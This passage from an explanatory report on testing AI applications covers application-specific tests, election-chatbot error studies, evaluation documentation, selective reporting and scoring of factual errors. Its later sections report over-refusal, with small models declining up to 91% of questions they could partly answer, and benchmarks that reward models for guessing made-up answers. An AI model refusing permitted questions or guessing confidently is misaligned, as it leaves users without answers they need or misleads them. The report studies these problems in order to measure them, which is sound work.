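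Resaro first compared the assistant's final answers with an answer key, claim by claim. It then tested whether the search had found the right documents and whether the answers were faithful to them. It ran both stages on altered and unaltered questions, which can show, for example, that spelling mistakes cause errors in the search rather than in the model. Resaro did not give important claims more weight than trivial ones, or ask each question several times to see whether the answer changed. It lists both of these weaknesses as areas for future work.

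Neither account of Resaro's tests includes the scores, and the organisers of the pilot did not ask for access to the results. The cases therefore show that companies can run tests of this kind at moderate cost, but not that the tests correctly predicted how the applications would perform in use, which is the main claim made for this approach.

### Scripted prompts and ordinary users

NIST's ARIA pilot comes closer to testing that claim, because it tested the same applications with fixed prompts, hostile testers and ordinary users. NIST (2025) had annotators review 508 conversations and asked the testers what they thought of the applications. The meal planner's results with fixed prompts were very different from its results with ordinary users, but this is less surprising given the prompts. Seven of the eight were questions about how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for July 4th, with variations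 such as a nut allergy or a budget of $50. The eighth was about adding cheese. This test would have very little breadth under IMDA's guidelines.

Testing with ordinary users also has a weakness, because users and expert reviewers can disagree. In the sessions with ordinary users, the meal planner's risk score was 3.56 out of 10 based on annotators' judgements, but 2.03 based on users' answers. For the application that discussed television series, users' answers produced the higher risk score, at 5.00 against 3.58. Because users cannot always recognise a bad answer and reviewers may not notice what spoils an application for users, the insurer should have claims experts read a sample of customers' conversations as well as asking customers whether they were satisfied.

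NIST has since proposed a more general method in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment from August 7 to October 6. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The framework describes four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The organisation puts its system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the qualities it wants to measure. NIST intends the framework to suit everything from older statistical models to AI agents. That flexibility makes it widely useful, but two organisations could follow it and still produce results that can't be compared.

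### Testing the product that people use

A dispute over the 2026 US midterms shows why a report must specify exactly what the testers tested. McQue reported on a study of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The public affairs firm Dewey Square Group ran the study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using real voters' questions.

In October, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's story. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

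Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. If so, Claude may have done worse in the test than it does in the product most voters use. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results from the web version. According to McQue, Microsoft also said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Anthropic's objection is legitimate, because one of its election safeguards directs people to accurate voting information, and a test that bypasses that safeguard cannot show whether it works. But if the web results were comparable, bypassing the safeguards cannot explain most of the errors. The best way to settle the matter would be to publish separate error rates for the two interfaces, based on the same questions asked on the same days. Wang and colleagues' finding that chat products did slightly worse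 than APIs does not support Anthropic's objection, although an average over nine benchmarks is weak evidence about a safeguard for election questions.

The developer interface is still worth testing, because other companies build their products on it. The insurer may be one of them, and it would not automatically get the safeguards in Anthropic's own chat product. NIST also used APIs in its pilot, with the important difference that they connected to the applications developers had submitted rather than to the models alone.

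Even the public version of a product can vary from one user to another. *AI and Elections*, by the States United Democracy Center, reports on 402 answers collected in January and February 2026 from a free ChatGPT account and from Google's AI under two conditions: a private browsing session and an account with a history of visiting sites sceptical of elections. The products directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. This study is better evidence of what voters would see than a test through a developer interface, but it covers only two companies' products and, in the main round, three states.

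### Results that nobody can compare

Supporters of common benchmarks object that buyers cannot compare scores when every application has its own test. If one insurer's assistant scores 88% on its own questions and a competitor's scores 92% on different ones, the competitor's test may have been easier. NIST says that comparisons between the three applications in its pilot are not meaningful because each had a different task. IMDA leaves the problem to future work and hopes that standard tests will eventually allow leaderboards for applications as well as models.

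For many decisions, this matters less than it seems. A company deciding whether to release a product can compare it with the previous version or with its own staff on the same questions. A buyer choosing between two products can run the same test on both if the suppliers allow it. A large insurer could spare the 150 hours that Resaro and Tookitaki spent on their test, but a small broker perhaps could not. Shared industry-wide tests would be more practical for smaller buyers. IMDA is developing some that cover facts about Singapore and Singapore law, but it considers bias in decisions and data leaks too dependent on context for a common test.

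### Developers who set their own exam

The more serious objection is that developers can choose the risks, the questions and the pass mark. Even an honest team can get a flattering result, because it can overlook the same risks in both the product and the test. Developers may also adjust an application until it passes a fixed set of questions, which makes the score a poor guide to how it will handle new ones. Keeping some questions hidden from the development team would reduce this problem.

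Outside testers help only partly, because they can score an application fairly while its deployer still has a large say in what they test. In the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, the deployers decided which risks mattered most, and there was time to test only some of them. Testers also had trouble getting access to data, system prompts and sometimes the application itself. About a third of Resaro's questions for Singapore Airlines were variations on the airline's own.

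Common benchmarks avoid this conflict of interest but may test the wrong task. The insurer could reasonably use a benchmark to shortlist models and then test its finished assistant before release. To trust that test's result, outsiders would need to see how the insurer chose its questions, what threshold it set beforehand and which answers failed.

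## The case for publishing how every score was obtained

Suppose an insurer's website states that its assistant answers 88% of policy questions correctly. A visitor can't tell who wrote the questions, who marked the answers or how many versions of the assistant the insurer tried before one reached 88%. Some evaluators therefore trust a score only as far as the evidence published with it supports it. They accept both common benchmarks and tests built for a single application, as long as outsiders can check the result.

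*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists the minimum evidence evaluators should publish: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and its settings, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. For example, if a second language model graded the answers, readers need to know its version and the instructions it was given.

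### From model cards to a shared database

Model cards, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents that accompany a model and set out its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. Several formats from 2025 add information that a model card can leave out. Audit Cards record who the evaluators are, what access they had to the system and how others reviewed their work. Eval Factsheets use a questionnaire to record who made a test, what it covers and how it works. EvalCards summarise a model's test results in a compact, uniform layout. STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, but its main principle applies to any subject. A developer should describe each test, its grading and any human results used for comparison in enough detail for an outside expert to judge the conclusion.

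Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, provides a common data format for test runs and a shared collection of results. Converters turn the output of testing software such as HELM into this format, so results from different testers end up in the same fields.

In June 2026 the EvalEval Coalition built on this work with Evaluation Cards, a public website separate from the similarly named EvalCards. The site combines test results from Every Eval Ever, model details from public catalogues, and benchmark descriptions that a language model compiles from papers and web pages.

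To decide what a card should contain, the coalition searched for papers on how to evaluate AI systems. Of 748 candidates, 52 met its criteria. Two reviewers separately extracted and classified 730 recommendations from these papers and agreed closely. The team sorted the recommendations into five stages: designing the test, preparing to run it, running it, maintaining it and publishing the results. It also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about which items they considered essential.

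The coalition left out fields for recommendations about decisions that evaluators rarely publish, such as pilot runs, because it didn't want to give them more forms to fill in. This makes a card easy to produce, but readers learn little from it about what the testers tried before the published run.

### Tracing a score to one measurement

Leaderboards usually record a score as a model, a benchmark and a number. The EvalEval Coalition replaces the benchmark's name with a path of up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite (a named collection such as Artificial Analysis's index), a single benchmark, a split (one part of that benchmark) and a metric. In the coalition's example, GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. A reader who saw only "MATH" might assume that the score covered every kind of problem in the family. The path shows that it is for accuracy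 on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

The insurer could cause the same confusion by reporting "88% on our policy test", because Version B scored 88% on both the original test and the rebuilt one. A full path would let a reader tell the two scores apart and trace the rebuilt test's score to the flood questions, where Version B scored only 74%.

The site then attaches four signals, or automatic checks, to the scores and benchmarks.

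| Signal | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the basic settings needed to repeat the test | Ignores other influences, such as hardware |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is filled in | A complete description can be of a poor test |
| Provenance | Who reported the score, and what risks are known for the benchmark | Reporters state their own relationship to the developer |
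| Comparability | Whether test conditions differ, or scores differ by more than 5% | Uses one threshold for all tests, whatever their size |

The site shows researchers which settings are missing and gives other readers a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The site gives no grades and sets no pass mark.

### What the audit of 5,816 models found

The EvalEval Coalition applied these checks to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Each of its four main findings is a share of a different total. Inconsistencies arise easily, even in the coalition's own paper, which mentions 10 interviews in the abstract and 12 in the main text.

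| Finding | Result | Measured across |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's description | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |
| Only one party reported a score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores differ by more than 5% | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores on the same metric from several organisations |

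For most tests, the first check covers only the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of its answer. A combination fails if either setting is missing. The maximum length was missing for 95.6% of combinations and the temperature for 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the check also requires a record of the testing software, the plan and the limits on the run. The plan and the limits were missing every time.

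Some of the tests behind the 96.5% figure may still be repeatable, since the database may have missed settings listed in a paper's appendix. The maximum output length also hardly matters when the answer is a single letter, though it can matter a lot when a model reasons at length and a low limit cuts it off.

Developers kept worse public records than outside testers did. The coalition had reports from both for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of them on average. The sample is small, and the outside testers' records were also poor.

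The 10.7% for benchmarks, equivalent to 3 fields out of 28, probably understates how well they are documented. The coalition had automatically compiled descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so many fields for the other two-thirds were probably empty regardless of how good the original papers were.

A score's only reporter can be an outside tester or the developer, so the 98.2% figure is not the share of scores that developers gave themselves. Reports from the developer alone were most common for tests of agents (15.1%) and general ability (12.5%), and rare for safety tests (0.8%).

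The finding that scores often disagree rests on the smallest sample, 181 groups, of which 94 (51.9%) disagreed. Across the roughly 900 pairs with several reporters, only 7.2% showed a gap above the threshold, presumably because reporters often used metrics that can't be compared. Chance differences can also exceed the threshold, since on a 30-question test a difference of two answers is enough. The 51.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often scores disagree in general. But it is still good evidence for publishing test settings, because without them a reader who finds two different scores can't tell whether the testers used different conditions or one of them made a mistake.

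### What NIST's drafts ask for

In January 2026 NIST published a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, numbered AI 800-2. The final part covers analysis and reporting.

NIST wants evaluators to state how uncertain each score is, using confidence intervals or standard errors, as Smith reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft names two sources of variation, the model's partly random answers and the choice of test questions, and warns that the prompt's format can add more. Evaluators should share the details of the test and consider publishing the result for each question as well as the total. The draft describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Evaluators should also qualify their claims. For example, the insurer could write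 that version B answered 88% of 400 policy questions correctly, but not that the assistant is "88% reliable".

The Princeton University researchers support releasing transcripts. In one example, they used a language model to check transcripts from a customer-service benchmark against a set of rules. The most common violation, for every model, was a wrong charge or refund, which the final scores would not have revealed. The researchers also found errors in the benchmark's answer key, which had made some agents look overconfident by marking their correct answers as wrong. Outsiders can find mistakes like these only if they can see individual answers.

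NIST does not appear to have issued a final version as of early December 2026, and NAAIMES still linked to the first draft in July. The final version may also get a new number, because the NIST centre responsible has changed its abbreviation from CAISI to CAISSI and its latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-801.

NIST has also drafted templates for the documents that accompany datasets and models. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) requires only identifying information in its basic template for models and makes evaluation optional. A more detailed default version recommends evaluation results but leaves outside testing and confidence intervals optional. A developer could therefore conform to either version without publishing any scores. The default version is stricter about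 datasets. If a dataset has a defined use, its provider must describe how its suitability for that use was checked. This requirement would apply to most published test sets.

The templates do not cover whole AI systems, because Amironesei and Dunietz consider documentation at that level less mature. The insurer could use them to document its model and its 400 questions, but not the search component, the filters or how these parts work together. NIST accepted comments until September 16 and planned a "possibly final" revision, which also does not seem to have appeared. NIST intends to propose the result as an international standard, which would still be voluntary.

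### Results that nobody publishes

Even a fully documented score can mislead if the tester chose it from many others. Suppose a software firm builds ten versions of the insurer's assistant, and each would answer 85% of customers' questions correctly in the long run. The firm tests each version on a different random set of 400 questions. Some scores will be too high and others too low by chance, and the best of the ten will be about 88% on average. If the firm publishes only that score, everything in its report can be true even though the score is almost three points too high.

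Chatbot Arena is a website that publicly ranks chatbots using votes from visitors, who compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that a few large developers could privately test many unreleased models there and keep the scores they disliked off the leaderboard. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

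The site's operators replied that they had published information about this kind of testing since March 2024 and that any developer was welcome to submit more models. They also argued that it made no sense to show scores for models the public could not use. That is reasonable for a ranking that helps people choose a product. Equal access would make the ranking fairer to developers, but it would not correct a score that was partly due to luck. New votes after the release would help, because luck in the private test does not affect them. The operators could also publish how many versions each developer tried, without naming the versions.

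NAAIMES asks evaluators who adjust their prompts or marking rules between runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Preregistration goes further, because testers publish their plan before they see any results. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, and the EvalEval Coalition found it empty for every benchmark.

### Blind testing by an outsider

An independent tester can make several of these choices instead of the developer. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Developers submit models voluntarily, and NIST runs them on data it keeps secret. Researchers can also contribute datasets and learn how leading models perform on them.

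According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will begin with models that process images as well as text. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. Language tasks will follow, so the programme is of little immediate use to the insurer. NIST cautioned that results from a few datasets may not predict performance elsewhere, and that it does not endorse the products it tests.

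Blind testing guards against leakage and stops a developer from choosing favourable test conditions. Selective reporting is harder to rule out. If a tester allows several private attempts and publishes only the result the developer prefers, the score has the same flaw as the best of ten attempts. The tester should therefore publish every result, or at least the number of attempts. Readers cannot inspect the questions, so they also have to trust the tester's judgement about them.

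The insurer could arrange something similar on a smaller scale. An outside firm could write 400 questions, keep them from the development team, test the finished assistant once and publish the score whatever it is. The firm would still have a reason to please a paying client, which is why ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer or deployer.

### Paperwork and low uptake

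Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation takes staff time and can delay a release, although good records can save work later. The EvalEval Coalition also concedes that forms and checklists are a burden and evaluators have not widely adopted them. Its solution is to collect information automatically, but software cannot recover settings, such as temperature, that were never recorded.

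Testing software could record most settings during the run. The insurer could save the model version, system prompt and temperature with each answer with almost no effort. Explaining why the 400 questions represent what customers ask takes more work, but a buyer would probably find that explanation more useful than the temperature.

Low uptake is the harder problem, because all of these formats are voluntary and the developers with the weakest evidence have the least reason to use them. The people the EvalEval Coalition interviewed generally liked Evaluation Cards, and one said the cards saved a lot of time. This suggests that readers would use them, but not that developers will publish more once their gaps are visible. Buyers could have more influence by asking for the records before signing a contract, and some developers also have legal duties to report.

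### Keeping some of the test secret

Publishing every question would make a test easier to check but would also increase the risk of leakage. ISED recommends holding back a large part of each test set, although evaluators still disagree about how much. Evaluators can then detect leakage by comparing scores on the published and hidden questions. Suppose the insurer publishes 100 of its questions and hides 300 similar ones. If the next version scores 97% on the published questions and 86% on the hidden ones, the developers have probably tuned it to the published ones.

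Some material is also dangerous to publish. A list of prompts that got past the assistant's safeguards would help attackers. ISED suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who may need the full details to fix the problem. The public should still learn how the evaluators built and checked the test set. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves most readers relying on someone else's check.

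### A complete record of a poor test

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, assessed NIST's draft by applying it to language models that recommend homes. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations also signed, argues that the most important decisions come at the start, when testers choose what to measure. It adds that testers without explicit guidance on civil rights can run a test well and still miss the most serious harms. The letter therefore asks NIST to recommend tests for discrimination wherever AI systems affect housing, lending, employment and similar areas.

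NFHA also had practical problems that better forms would not have solved. Its automated scoring missed made-up content and faulty prompts, which staff found only by checking the raw data. NFHA warns that a company may withdraw the model used for grading. After that, nobody can repeat the test exactly, however complete the record is.

The EvalEval Coalition accepts that its completeness score does not measure how rigorous a test is. The insurer could fill in all 28 fields for its policy questions without ever testing the fast-track recommendations. But a careful reader of the completed card would at least see that the test contained no insurance claims.

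## How to count factual errors and refusals to answer

Before testers report an error rate, they have to decide what counts as an error. A one-word answer is easy to mark, but a long one may mix true and false statements, and a refusal is neither true nor false. Testers therefore use different methods for short answers, long answers, answers based on documents, and questions the application cannot answer.

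### Short questions answered from memory

The simplest method is to ask for a single fact. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 short questions on subjects from art to television. Models answer without searching the web, and a model grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50% in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), but those scores are now only of historical interest. The paper left open whether a model that answers short questions correctly is also accurate in longer answers.

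SimpleQA's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two rates. A model that answers one question correctly and declines the rest gets 100% on the second rate, but its F1 is close to zero.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found many faults in the original SimpleQA questions. Some official answers were wrong, nearly a third of the questions asked for a date, and 119 asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. The team kept 1,000 questions after steps that included removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and checking conflicting sources. They also set an acceptable range for numeric answers. For example, any longitude from 33.7586 to 33.8022 is counted as correct for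 Lilongwe.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in September 2025 with an F1 of 55.6. The team favored hard questions, which makes it easier to tell strong models apart but exaggerates how often they would fail on ordinary questions. When the team had to choose between similar questions, it preferred ones that three leading models had all failed, and at the end it discarded questions that all of them could answer. The last step alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test based on questions that interest many users, with answers that Wikipedia supports, but it also keeps only questions that are difficult for models.

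Even short answers can be hard to mark. Haas and colleagues had a model mark the same answers ten times, then read the answers whose marks varied most. One question asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, and the expected answer was seven. A model replied that he had been there a long time but that the show gives no exact number. This could count as a false statement about the show or as a refusal. The insurer would have the same problem with "You may be covered, but please check with our team", so it should write a rule for such answers before marking starts.

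### Long answers split into claims

For long answers, IMDA recommends splitting the text into short, separate claims, by hand or with a language model, and comparing each claim with the expected answer. This gives two measures:

Precision = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

Completeness = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the expected answer

Suppose a customer asks the insurer's assistant what to do about a burst pipe. The expected answer has eight points, from turning off the water to keeping receipts. The assistant makes five claims. Four match the expected answer, and one wrongly tells the customer to throw away ruined carpets before an assessor has seen them. Precision is 4/5, or 80%, and completeness is 4/8, or 50%. To measure completeness, testers must count only the claims that match a point in the expected answer. Otherwise, the assistant could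 raise its score by adding true but irrelevant statements.

IMDA suggests that a question-answering application may put precision first, because users can ask for anything missing. A customer who wants more detail can do this, but one who has never heard of the flood exclusion won't know to ask about it.

FActScore, a metric from 2023, measures precision by checking each claim against trusted documents. SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, checks claims with web searches instead. An open question such as "Tell me about Lisbon" has no complete reference answer, so the researchers measure completeness against K, the number of facts they assume a reader wants. If K is 20 and an answer contains 15 supported facts, completeness is 75%. The tester chooses K, and a larger K can lower the score of a short, accurate answer.

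The result also depends on what counts as one claim. IMDA splits a shop's reply about returning headphones into five claims, including that the company will pay a full refund and that it will do so within 5 to 7 business days. If only the number of days is wrong, precision is 80%. A tester who treats those two claims as one would count one error in four claims, for a precision of 75%.

Some claims cannot be settled from the source. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had DeepSeek Flash make five claims about each of 20 people on FActScore's list. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted 5 and didn't settle the other 12. Precision is 83% if testers count the unsettled claims as failures and 94% if they leave them out. The model that checked the claims had originally marked 20 as contradicted, four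 times the final count, and the team overturned 15 of those by hand.

### Answers based on supplied documents

Grounding tests also split an answer into claims, but they compare each one with the documents the application received. The grounding or faithfulness score is the share of claims that those documents support. If the assistant makes four claims about flood cover and the retrieved passages support three, the score is 75%. The fourth claim may still be true, so testers should not report 25% as the rate of false claims.

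A vague answer such as "Please consult your policy documents" can avoid every grounding error because it contains nothing that the policy contradicts. To handle this, FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind launched in December 2024, uses model graders to check first whether the response properly addresses the request, and then whether the supplied document supports it. A response that fails the first check gets no credit, even if it is well grounded.

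Summaries have the opposite problem, since a summary that copies its source word for word gets a perfect score for both grounding and completeness. IMDA therefore suggests also measuring the summary's length relative to the source. When there is no expected summary, the free tool RAGAS can estimate completeness. It picks out key phrases from the source, writes questions about them and has a language model answer those questions using only the summary. The score is the share of correct answers. This saves a lot of work, but someone still has to judge which details matter.

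The Singapore Academy of Law and IMDA tested GPT-Legal, which summarises court judgments, in three ways. To check the legal wording, they measured how many words and phrases the summaries shared with reference summaries. They also checked whether the judgment supported each sentence, and people then reviewed the summaries for subtler errors. After these tests, the developers added user warnings that highlight paragraphs with weak support and flag any name that appears in the summary but not in the judgment.

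### Questions the application cannot answer

An application should decline questions outside its subject and questions that its documents do not answer. A simple rule can detect a fixed refusal message, but a person or a model grader has to identify free-form refusals. IMDA advises concentrating on requests close to the boundary of what the application should handle, such as asking a flight-booking assistant to book a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket. The insurer could ask its application whether a competitor's policy covers floods.

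It is often hard to prove that a model could not have known an answer. De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, solved this by recording volunteers who read neutral sentences aloud while holding one hand in cold or warm water. Seven models were given only the transcripts and asked to rate each speaker's pain from 1 to 10. A transcript such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks" contains no clue about pain, so the right response is to decline. Six models declined at least 99% of the time, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, declined 91% of the time. In other recordings the speakers stated their pain level, and every model reported it correctly in about 94% of cases or more. This second test is needed because a model that refuses everything would pass the first.

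De and Pavuluri then added pressure to the prompts, for example by writing that a physician needed a number immediately and that refusing was not an option. When forced to answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a confident pain score in 53% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 76%, compared with at most 15% for the others. Answering should not count against a model when the prompt forbids refusal, but the model can still show low confidence, as most of them did. The test covered only 51 speakers and one clinical task. Still, Gemini 2.5 Flash had looked as reliable as the larger models when the prompts were polite, which is a good reason to include insistent customers in the insurer's test.

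### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary benchmarks encourage models to make things up. They trace the problem to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate text, and facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to learn this way. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

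Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give that answer the same score as a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while declining scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave at most partial credit. The researchers doubt that extra tests for made-up answers will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

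They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the rule in advance. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises this to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

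Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on SimpleQA with four models that newer ones have since replaced. Their published scores imply the following results when the questions mentioned no penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 |
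| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last on accuracy, 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4, but second if each wrong answer loses a point. The researchers used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison of the models, so the change in ranking is more informative than either ranking.

They also tried to reduce errors by having each model answer every question twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to reject this method even though it removed about two-thirds of the errors. The method also misses mistakes that a model makes every time. When Meyer and colleagues had two models answer trivia questions repeatedly, the models repeated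 6 of their 17 errors in all three extra answers.

None of this proves that developers have rejected safer models because of benchmark scores, but there is evidence that rewards affect how often a model guesses. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), training with a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

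### Whether models follow a stated penalty

One objection to penalizing wrong answers is that telling a model about the penalty often makes little difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that 11 leading models almost never declined to answer at any penalty tested, from 1 to 100 points per wrong answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also reports that refusals stayed rare as penalties rose, even when the instructions told models to take their uncertainty into account.

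The four models in Kalai and colleagues' test declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the double-answer check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. Models trained under the old scoring might be expected to behave like this, so these results don't refute the argument about incentives. But they suggest that adding a sentence to the test instructions is not enough to stop models guessing.

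The opposite failure is over-refusal, where a model declines questions it could have answered. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the refusal rate by less than one percentage point. The refusal rate therefore depended much more on the wording of the instruction than on the threshold.

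These refusals also withheld correct answers. When Moon made the same models answer every question, they got 35% to 61% right. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses that a careful model should have withheld, but refusing nine questions in ten makes an assistant nearly useless. Larger models may behave differently, but the insurer should still check how many good answers disappear after adding an instruction such as "Say you don't know if you are unsure".

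Moon also tried having separate software withhold an answer when the model's estimated chance of being right fell below a threshold. By design, refusals rise with the threshold. The software worked better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%, but after Moon tuned it on one set of questions and applied it to another, it did worse at 75%. An insurer that wants such a threshold would need to set it using its own customers' questions.

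### What a wrong answer costs the insurer

On the rebuilt test, version A of the insurer's assistant again answers 340 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines 40. Version B again answers 352 correctly, but this time it declines none and gets 48 wrong, so which version is better depends on the scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 88.0% |
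| F1, as in SimpleQA | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| Penalty of 1 per wrong answer | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Penalty of 3 | 70.0% | 52.0% |
| Penalty of 9 | 40.0% | −20.0% |

With a penalty of *k* points for each wrong answer, A scores 340 − 20*k* and B scores 352 − 48*k*, so A overtakes B once *k* exceeds 12/28, or about 0.43. B in effect answers 40 more questions than A, getting 12 right and 28 wrong. The insurer has to decide whether it wants the assistant to answer questions when it has only a 30% chance of being right.

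F1 also ranks version A first, but it penalises wrong answers by an amount that changes with the score and that few readers would know. Answering one more question raises F1 if the answer's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 55.6% therefore benefits from any guess that is at least 28% likely to be right, whereas version A benefits only if the guess is at least about 45% likely to be right.

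AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1 for its main index. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly in April 2026, a record at the time, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Somewhat less than 40% of all its responses were wrong, because the rate leaves out the questions it answered correctly. The insurer's version B has a hallucination rate of 100% because it never declines, although only 12% of its answers are wrong. The rate helps show whether a model guesses or declines when it can't answer correctly, but it is misleading without the three underlying counts.

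Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm in a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the application and its users. An insurer testing its own assistant can do this much more easily. Suppose a right answer saves a $6 phone call, while a wrong one costs an average of $18 in complaints, corrections and compensation. A customer who gets a refusal still phones, so the insurer saves nothing. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 18/6, or 3. Over the 400 questions, A saves a net $1,680 and B $1,248.

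This calculation treats a refusal as harmless, but customers who type out a question, get no answer and then have to phone may be annoyed or give up. Still, with a penalty of 3, each refusal would have to do $10.80 worth of harm before B became the better choice. That seems unlikely for most questions about a policy, though it might not be for a customer whose house is flooding at night.

A single average penalty also treats a mistake about office hours like one about flood cover. The insurer can set separate penalties for different topics and keep its hard gate on false assurances of flood cover. Its report should give the right, wrong and declined counts separately, state any penalty it used and justify it by the harm an error does. A reader who disagrees about the harm can then recalculate the score with a different penalty.

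### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

An assistant can also give a confidence level with each answer, so that staff know which ones to check. This works best if the confidence levels are well calibrated. In an example that Kalai and colleagues borrow, it rains on about 70% of the days for which a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Testers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

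| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.5 points, and the assistant is overconfident in every group. With a penalty of 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. It would correctly withhold the answers in the last group, but overconfidence would lead it to give the 30 answers in the middle group. Only 70% of those are right, so they earn 21 points and lose 27.

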